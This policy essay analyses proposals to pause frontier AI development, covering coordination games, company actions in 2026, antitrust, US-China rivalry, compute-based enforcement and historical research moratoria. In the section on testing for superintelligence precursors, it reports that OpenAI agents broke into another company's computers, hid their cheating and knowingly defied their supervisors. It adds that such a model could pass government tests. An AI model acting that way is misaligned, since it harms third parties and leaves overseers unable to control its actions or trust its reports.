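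Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate a slowdown lasting many years, as described in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and so thinks a short pause would not be enough, especially if only one company paused.

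Others dispute Patel's timing. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) accepts that coordinating a pause now would be hard but argues that it would be harder once AI had reached human level. Waiting would at least give the public time to see the danger. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduces a debate between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." It is also unclear how much time there is to wait. Kokotajlo sees an over 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%.

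Some opponents fear that a pause would never end, whatever its purpose. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI's rapid progress depends on a surge of investment, which a pause would destroy. Investors would be hard to win back, and progress would have to wait for chips to get cheaper. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares this fear to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could do so much good.

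Grace is probably right that somebody would want to restart. But if the pause lasted 20 years because investors had left, instead of the two years that voters approved, the losses from the delay would be ten times as large. By the break-even rule, the pause would then have to reduce risk by ten times as much to be justified.

### Safety work during a pause for basic needs

"To feed and house everyone" also answers Patel's question, but it gives AI researchers nothing to do. A legislature could spend five years setting up a benefits system while nobody learned anything new about controlling AI. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 20%. If safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, it falls to about 12% after five years. If safety research stops during the pause, it is still 20%.

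The pause could also end too early or too late. If it ended within a year because Congress passed income support for displaced workers, the risk would still be 18%, even with steady research. If it lasted until everyone in the world had at least one social protection benefit, which at the recent pace would be in 2063, the risk would fall to about 0.4%. But by then more than 2 billion people would have died of ordinary causes, and better AI might have saved some of them.

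Safety research might slow during a pause unless the law protected it. Much of it happens at AI companies, which could cut it if they had no new models to prepare for release. A ban written too broadly could also forbid experiments that researchers need. But a pause would free skilled people from making models more capable, and a government could pay some of them to make models safer. Tying the pause to basic needs would not by itself protect or fund safety research, so a legislature would have to write those provisions into the law separately.

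Meeting people's needs could be a reason to wait longer. In Bostrom's model, healthier and more comfortable people have more to lose from a failed launch and more time to let the risk fall. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50%, an extreme drop in ordinary deaths lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. In Jones' model, richer people should stop using dangerous AI sooner. A country that had just met all its citizens' basic needs would therefore have less reason to take the risk than before, but a pause tied only to those needs would end at that point.

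## Whether companies and countries would stop together

The break-even rule treats a pause as a single decision. In practice, several companies and at least two governments would each have to stop, and each could lose by stopping while the others carried on. A pause worth having if everyone joined might therefore never start, or might collapse before its condition was met. Either way, it would fail test 4 (the pause can last until then).

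### When each side races and when each side waits

Suppose two sides, A and B, each choose whether to stop or race. The table ranks each side's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's number first. Both sides want to win above all.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two companies or countries, A and B, each choose whether to race or stop, and a higher number means a better outcome. If B stops, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2, although they would each have got 3 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

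If both sides fear the technology more than they want to win, each side's first choice is for both to stop, and its second is to race while the other stops.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by doing what B does. Neither wants to restart if both have stopped, or to stop first if both are racing. This is an assurance game, in which mistrust alone can keep the race going.

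A promise to stop if the other side stops is credible only with the second set of payoffs, because A would then want to keep the promise once B had stopped. With the first set, A would break it, and B knows this. So for the promise to work, both sides must prefer a joint stop to racing alone, and each must believe that the other does.

How sure A has to be that B will stop depends on how bad it is to stop alone. If the numbers in the second table are read as amounts and not just rankings, A gains one point by stopping if B stops and loses one if B races, so it should stop if B is more than 50% likely to. If stopping alone scored −6 instead of 1, A would risk losing eight points to gain one, and would need to be about 89% sure. So a government could sincerely want everyone to stop and still race. Having more rivals makes it harder to be sure that they will all stop. If A has five and each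 is 90% likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

### The coordinated pausing scheme

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out in 2023 how AI companies might make such a promise to each other. Work would continue until somebody's model turned out to be dangerous, and then everyone would stop related work. The scheme has five steps:

1. *Evaluation.* Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
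2. *Individual pause.* If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. *Shared pause.* The other developers hear of the failure from the company, the public record or a third party, and they stop the same kinds of work.
4. *Investigation.* The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
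5. *Release.* Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest that this might be stricter than the threshold for stopping.

They don't specify how dangerous a model must be to fail or which other models count as similar. The second step also can't work for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it run) are free to download, because nobody can restrict access to copies people already have.

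There are four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who holds the companies to it.

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contract penalties | The developers together |
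| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

The voluntary version barely changes the payoffs, so it works only among companies that already prefer a joint stop. A contract penalty makes it less attractive to continue while others stop, but a company that expects to earn more than the penalty can pay it and continue. Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what would help society and what companies might accept. However, companies could lose billions of dollars because of one organization's judgment.

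Even with a good auditor, companies would have different interests. Alaga and Schuett warn that when several auditors share the work, a developer that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. When each company decides for itself, those whose models passed will probably want to resume before the one whose model failed.

### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, even if their motive is safety. Alaga and Schuett guess that separate agreements between each developer and a third party would avoid the problem, but they say they are not antitrust experts.

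On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow their products' improvement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint cites no leaked emails and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman, the head of OpenAI, then said that his company would not wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety fears are fake, but they treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

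The lawsuit makes coordination harder whether or not it succeeds. In an assurance game, each side has to tell the other that it would stop, and the plaintiffs are using such statements as evidence of a conspiracy.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from a different political direction in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies may not need a waiver for much of their joint safety work, because existing law allows more of it than the debate suggests. Sharing test results is presumably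 easier to defend than agreeing on a date for the next model. A law that ordered every company to stop would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

### What the companies did in 2026

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for others. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

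Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Conditional cooperation is supposed to begin this way, with one side taking a low-risk step and the other following. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a lead. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

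Anthropic took a more expensive step in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on that post added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. Amodei also called for a law that would include limits on the speed of AI progress, but he still described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

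A delay at one company probably does little to postpone dangerous AI, because its rivals keep working. The delay is more useful as a signal. A company that only wanted to win would be less willing to give up six weeks, so rivals have some reason to believe Anthropic would join a longer stop. Lifland thinks Amodei's essay is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough.

Speed limits like the ones Amodei wants would require a way to measure how capable a model is. Suppose companies agreed to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

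A limit on perplexity could push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company could then technically comply with the agreement while still competing to build more capable models, so its rivals would have less reason to trust the agreement.

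### Whether slowing down suits the leaders

Critics attribute these proposals to the companies' self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* lists further advantages for the leading companies. A voluntary slowdown could put off stricter laws such as Sanders' bill, expensive safety standards could keep out smaller competitors, and the companies would have time to earn back the enormous sums they had spent on their models. A slowdown would also give them a respectable excuse if progress were stalling anyway.

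The design of a pause determines whether it helps the leading company. If everyone has to freeze training, a company that is three months ahead keeps its lead and can sell the best model for as long as the pause lasts. If the rules instead cap models at the leader's present level, rivals can keep training until they catch up. The leader should therefore prefer a freeze, and its rivals a cap. The critics' explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's six-week delay well, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. Their charge is stronger against the request for an antitrust exemption, which would help established companies coordinate.

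The charge of self-interest is a good reason to keep the leading companies from writing the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented, because a policy that makes people safer can also benefit a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a different complaint, that Anthropic speeds up the race by competing to lead it. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks a leading company can do more to move its rivals toward safer practices.

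### Washington, Beijing and the size of the lead

Trump's public position matches the first table. After Amodei's September essay, he played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). China's government speaks more favorably of cooperation. A foreign ministry spokesman said that all parties should work together on AI, and Xi Jinping has called for a global framework to govern it. These statements are weak evidence of which table describes China, because in both tables a side is better off if its rival stops, so a government that meant to race would also praise restraint.

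Amodei's plan made it easy for Beijing to refuse. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the plan sought Chinese cooperation while asking Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, but he puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Without a deal, the United States could take that much time and stay ahead only if it also held China back. But each measure that holds China back gives Chinese leaders more reason to think the slowdown is a way to beat them.

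The size of the American lead over China depends on the measure. Castillo and Chan report that Chinese models are often cheaper to use than advanced American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. Companies may also have better models they have not released. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland, who wants a slowdown lasting many years, thinks the lead is nowhere near long enough for that without an agreement with China.

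The United States and China have agreed on very little so far. At a summit in Washington in late September, they decided to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The channel could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't commit either country to pausing AI development.

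In the same week, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports, tech executives urged the United Nations to act. The United Nations could host negotiations or appoint inspectors, but it could not impose a pause on the United States or China, since each can veto any Security Council resolution. In December, The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quoted Amodei on what he would think "if there was a truly global, verifiable pause". The condition matters because someone can reject a pause that only one side keeps and still favor one that everyone keeps, the preference shown in the second table.

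A US lead of 6 to 12 months over China would be too short for almost any pause tied to basic needs. Congress might pass income support for displaced workers in that time, but a pause that lasted until every country had a social protection floor would outlast the lead by decades, so it would need China's agreement from the start.

### When one country finishes its safety net first

Another problem with an agreement to stop until basic needs are met is that countries will meet them at different times. A safety condition is easier to share. If researchers in one country learn how to control a dangerous model, they can publish the method, and every country has reason to want the others to use it, since an AI that escapes in one place can do damage everywhere. But welfare programs mostly help people in the country that runs them, so a pension system in Denmark does not help a laid-off worker in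 Brazil.

Suppose two countries, North and South, are equally good at AI and agree to pause until they have safety nets for displaced workers. North needs two years to build one and South needs six, with or without a pause. Until a country has its safety net, it scores each year as in the second table: 4 if both stop, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if it stops alone. Once it has the net, it no longer fears for its workers and wants the benefits of AI, so it scores each year 4 if it races alone, 3 if both race, 2 if both stop and 1 if it stops alone.

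The scores are invented, but adding them up over six years shows how much depends on the rule for ending the pause.

| Rule | North's total | South's total |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 16 | 12 |
| Each resumes when its own net is ready, and South keeps waiting | 24 | 12 |
| The same rule, but South resumes when North does | 20 | 16 |
| Both wait until both nets are ready | 16 | 24 |
| Both resume after four years | 18 | 20 |

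If each country follows its own condition, North resumes after two years. South must then either fall behind for four more years or break its promise, and it does better by breaking it. In practice, the pause therefore ends when the first country meets its condition, and workers in the slower country face AI without the protection the pause was meant to give them. South could avoid openly breaking its promise by passing a minimal safety net and declaring its condition met.

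The danger would be greatest if the country that finished first was also close behind the leader in AI. If China built its safety net a year before the United States did, Chinese companies could use that year to overtake American ones. American negotiators would foresee this and might refuse to sign.

A common condition, under which both countries wait until both safety nets are ready, solves South's problem but creates one for North. In the example, North gains two points a year from the shared pause while it builds its own net, then loses one point a year while it waits for South. After six years, North is no better off than it would have been without an agreement, and if South took seven years, North would have done better not to sign. Once North's net is ready, South also couldn't keep North in the pause by threatening to resume, because North would rather have both countries race than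 both stop. Keeping North in the pause would require some other penalty, such as a loss of trade.

North could shorten its wait by helping South. If money and advice from North let South finish in four years, North's total would rise from 16 to 18, minus the cost of the help, and South would get 22. A common condition, unlike separate national ones, therefore gives a rich country a selfish reason to pay for a poor country's safety net. But it could also tempt South to work slowly until North paid.

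A common date is easier to agree on because neither country has to judge the other's benefits system. With a date four years away, both countries do better than with no agreement, and neither can prolong the pause by stalling. But South would resume two years before its workers were protected, because the pause would end on a fixed date rather than when the condition was met.

The countries could combine the two rules and wait until both safety nets are ready, but for no more than four years. South would then know how long it had, and North would know the most it could lose by waiting. South needs six years to prepare its safety net without help, so the promise to its workers would still depend on how much North was willing to pay.

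## How a pause would be enforced

Whatever rule two countries choose for ending a pause, each has to stop its own companies and make sure the other has done the same. That means defining what the pause forbids, then finding and punishing people who do it anyway, including those who work abroad.

### Five things a rule could restrict

| What the rule restricts | What officials can see | What they miss |
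|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large groups of chips, their power use, company records | Small hidden sites, and gains from better algorithms |
| Model capabilities | Test results for models they know about | Secret models, and abilities that nobody tested for |
| Data center construction | Permits, grid connections, building sites | What existing centers are training |
| Chip sales | The output of a few factories, and shipments | Chips already sold, and chips that people rent |
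| Deployment | Products on the market | Models that a company uses only internally |

Construction, chip sales and product releases are fairly easy to see, but a company can make a more dangerous model without any of them. People fear a model's capabilities, which are the hardest thing to check. Most detailed treaty proposals use training compute as a compromise, though they disagree about how much to allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a hard limit. The strictest forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the loosest allows up to 10²⁷.

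### What the data center bill would stop

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, restricts the construction of AI data centers. A site counts as one if it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", or if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling. An inspector could check the power limits against a wiring diagram. But the bill does not define "at scale", so a court might have to decide whether a hospital that runs a diagnostic model for 300 doctors has an AI data center.

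The bill needs the vague test because the precise one would let a lot through. About 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual yardstick for AI hardware, draw 10 megawatts. On the assumptions of Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, each chip performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. To complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, the size at which the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's pause would begin, they would need

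10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 8 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 million seconds

or about two weeks.

Companies could also do this in their existing data centers, which may keep training and serving models. S. 4214 forbids "upgrading" them but doesn't define the word. Replacing old chips with newer ones probably counts as upgrading, since the bill includes equipment and server racks in its definition of a data center. If a court disagreed, companies could multiply their computing power in the same buildings.

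The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center and could check them with subpoenas, written questions and inspections. The reports would have to cover financing, water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, among other things. They wouldn't have to include how many chips a center has or which models it trains, so the required information wouldn't show whether a center was training a frontier model.

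### Deciding what counts as superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act restricts capabilities as well as compute, but descriptions of the bill differ on what counts as superintelligence. The summary by Sanders and Casar includes systems that only match human abilities, while Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that a system must exceed them to qualify. Under Cappelletti's description, a system that only matches human abilities might be legal.

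The bill's list of "precursor" traits may cover models that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece that quotes the bill's text, explains that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six listed traits. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Read literally, the ban could apply to anyone who has downloaded such a model.

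The sponsors have a good reason to include precursors. A ban on superintelligence alone would apply only after somebody had built it, when it might be too late to enforce anything. But most of these traits come in degrees. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Even a skinny bill would have to specify how much AI help to allow in such research.

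Officials would then have to test for these abilities in models that may not cooperate. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's computers tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. A dangerous model that behaved this way during a government test could still pass it.

### What size of project could stay hidden

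A limit on compute is easier to check because it applies to chips, which take up space and use electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into watching the chips that governments know about, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones.

Monitoring chips in known locations mostly requires access to the data centers that house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes pointing cameras at the chips to show whether anyone adds, removes or alters them. Inspectors might also monitor network traffic to make it harder for someone to move a model elsewhere. If inspectors still can't tell what a data center is being used for, Koopmanschap and Barten would have them switch it off.

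Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all of those chips, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. A registry could record each chip's path from the factory to a monitored data center, and in the worst case governments could halt production.

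Hidden chips are the weak point, because a small site looks like any other building.

| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Power | What a satellite sees |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody tried to hide them. This conclusion rests on a single study, whose software recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. If owners did try to hide their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden centers of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. With 100,000 chips, the run of 10²⁵ operations would take a day and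 a half. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and expects that about a million would remain unaccounted for even after more work.

Parshall thinks electricity data could reveal much smaller sites. He starts from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and forbid keeping more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. The chip limit matches the ban on larger runs, since 16 H100s running nonstop for two years would perform about 8 × 10²³ operations, just below the forbidden amount.

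Sixteen chips and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households, while most businesses use far less power when they are closed. In one set of measurements, fewer than 1% of buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts had such steady use, so a group of chips with its own electricity meter would stand out. Utilities already search for customers like this. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as 16 chips. The utility compared the power it sent down each line with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

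A more careful violator might hide the chips inside a larger business that already uses a lot of power. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites big enough to hide 16 chips, and asks how many an inspector would have to visit at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 131 of them hide chips, the chance that *n* visits all miss is about

(1 − 131/235,000)ⁿ

This falls to 5% after roughly 5,400 visits, or about 2,700 a year over two years. Parshall's more exact method gives 2,649 a year.

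| Size of the secret training run (operations) | Hidden sites needed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |

Big secret projects are easier to catch because they need more sites, and finding one site could expose the rest. The smallest run in the table is the hardest to find, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's pause would begin at that size. Catching it would take almost as many visits as America's workplace safety agency makes in a year (roughly 30,000), or about 40,000 in Parshall's worst case.

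These figures assume that inspectors find the chips whenever they visit the right building, that the chips run on grid power, and that inspectors can trust the utility's data. The American government can trust data from utilities at home, but American inspectors in China would depend on Chinese utilities. Satellites can be used without anyone's permission, but they can't detect sites that draw much less than 10 megawatts.

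### Why a fixed compute limit wears out

If better algorithms make training more efficient by a factor *g* each year, the compute needed for a given ability halves every

ln 2 ÷ ln g years

Parshall uses a factor of 3 for recent progress, which gives a halving time of about seven and a half months. For progress under a strict treaty, he uses a factor of 1.5 from an earlier analysis, which gives about 20 months. The table shows how much compute a developer would need today to match the best legal model of each later year if a treaty set a fixed limit of 10²⁵ operations per run.

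| Years into the pause | Slow progress (factor of 1.5) | Recent progress (factor of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 5.9 × 10²⁹ |

If progress continues at its recent rate for five years, a developer could obey the compute limit and still build a system that would take 243 times as much compute to build today.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller projects. This is a serious problem for a pause tied to basic needs, which might last for decades. At the recent pace, everyone in the world would have at least one social protection benefit in 2063. To hold AI at today's level until then, even if efficiency improved slowly, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁵ to about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one H100 performs in about an hour. Efficiency gains may run out long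 before that, since a given ability presumably requires some minimum amount of compute, though nobody knows how much.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, and use interviews and whistleblowers to check for violations. This would slow progress, because researchers usually need chips to test their ideas. But inspectors can't detect a good idea from electricity use, or withdraw it once someone has published it.

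### Whether the penalties would deter anyone

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would set prison terms of up to 20 years, which its sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Their summary doesn't explain the phrase, but it presumably means losing the federal charter that the Act would require.

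According to Reason, the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone meant to break the law. This makes it harder for an executive to ignore a worrying test result and later claim not to have known. Combined with a vague definition, the recklessness standard could also scare engineers away from lawful work. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids.

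The penalty needed to deter someone depends on how likely they are to get caught. Parshall uses a standard rule from the study of inspections, in which a person who simply weighs gains against losses breaks the rules when

chance of getting caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain from breaking a pause equals the penalty, a 50% chance of getting caught is enough to deter a violation. If the gain is 19 times the penalty, the chance has to be 95%. Someone who expects superintelligence to make them the richest person in history may not care much about losing a company, especially one with no other business, and would probably worry more about prison.

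S. 4214 sets no fine or prison term. The Secretary of Energy could make future permits depend on compliance, but that threat is weak while construction is banned. The government could presumably ask a court to stop an illegal project, and a data center under construction is hard to hide. Hawley's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing a system without complying with a federal testing program. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend about $1.8 billion a day in 2026, so the minimum fine would be a negligible expense for them.

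### Reaching companies abroad

Because the American lead over China is short, a pause also has to cover companies abroad. American law can't forbid a company in Shanghai from training a model, but it can affect the supply of chips.

S. 4214 would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for use in AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale elsewhere. The ban would apply to every country without laws comparable to those that would lift the American moratorium, including laws to protect workers and share AI companies' wealth. The United States doesn't have such a set of laws, and hardly any other country does. Germany, for example, would have to pass something like Sanders' program before it could buy American hardware for a large AI project.

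The export ban may slow frontier AI more than the construction ban would. If "upgrading" includes replacing chips, American companies would have almost nowhere at home to put new ones, and the export ban would close most foreign markets. But it would also give other countries a reason to buy Chinese chips instead, and it would treat allies who wanted to cooperate on safety much like rivals who didn't.

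An export ban also doesn't obviously cover rented chips, because a company that rents computing time over the internet never receives any hardware. In November 2026, the United States issued an interim rule to address this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule shows that Washington is willing to regulate how people use chips abroad, as well as where the chips go. But it depends on data center owners knowing who their customers are and telling the truth about them, and it doesn't cover chips that China makes for itself.

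The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies, and export controls. Roll Call reports that the new AI department would have to work with the State Department to pursue these agreements. Scher and colleagues list economic sanctions and visa bans as measures against countries that refuse to join, and would have the coalition disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. Disrupting a project could be more dangerous than the project itself if the countries involved have nuclear weapons.

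### Why a later pause is harder to enforce

Efficiency gains also make a pause harder to enforce if it starts late. Suppose training a dangerous model today takes a data center with 10,000 chips. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, training a similar model in the same amount of time will take about 1,100 chips in two years and about 120 in four. Inspectors would then have to find something the size of a shipping container instead of an unusual building with huge coolers.

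Scher and colleagues add that chips will spread and that more companies may learn to make them, which would weaken the controls on supply. They also worry that AI will start to speed up its own development. Dickens argues that if one person in a garage with the latest model can do AI research that once took a team of PhDs, that research becomes much harder to catch. By then companies would also be making far more money from AI, so they would lobby harder against a pause.

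Waiting could help inspectors, because chips might by then have tamper-resistant monitoring built in. Dickens also concedes that job losses could turn the public against AI and create enough political will to outweigh the money. This matters most for a pause over livelihoods, which may not win enough votes until many people have lost their jobs. But by the time AI can replace that many office workers, it can probably also do much of an AI researcher's job.

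## How conditional pauses have ended

Even if inspectors could enforce an AI pause, someone would still have to end it. Pauses in other fields give some idea of how that might happen. Two pauses on biology research ended, one after seven months and the other after about three years. Pauses on new nuclear plants in California and on commercial whaling began decades ago and are still in force.

### Biologists and their funders

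In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying a cancer virus's genes might escape from a laboratory. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the biochemist Paul Berg convened a small group of scientists in April 1974. In July they published a letter asking for a moratorium until an international conference had assessed the hazards and researchers had procedures for containing them. Everybody complied, although the moratorium was voluntary.

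About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Their summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), credits the new methods with "remarkable potential" for basic research, so they had good reason to look for a safe way to continue. They matched precautions to risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care, riskier ones needed special rooms and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and a few stayed off limits. The moratorium had lasted seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

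In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. The pause was to last until officials had a policy for deciding which experiments to fund. NIH lifted it in December 2017, when its parent department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals. The government that had imposed the pause, rather than the researchers, had the power to meet the condition for ending it, and government health agencies wanted some of the research to go ahead.

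### California's wait for a nuclear waste site

In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. The Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) quotes the law as requiring "a demonstrated technology or means" of disposal. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026) explains that the state's energy commission must also find that the requirement has been met.

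The utility PG&E, which had hoped to build several plants along the coast, challenged the law and lost at the Supreme Court in 1983. The Court left safety decisions to the federal government but let the state decide whether nuclear power made economic sense, which was hard to judge while nobody knew what disposal would cost. Similarly, if Congress took over AI safety regulation and overrode state laws, a state might find a pause based on livelihoods easier to defend than one based on safety.

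After that, PG&E could do little except wait. Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the federal government was supposed to start accepting waste by 1998, but legal, technical and management problems delayed the project. E&E News' *California Dems push Congress on nuclear waste* (2026) reports that two of the state's representatives were still complaining in June that Congress had not found a permanent solution. In fifty years, the energy commission has never found that the condition was met.

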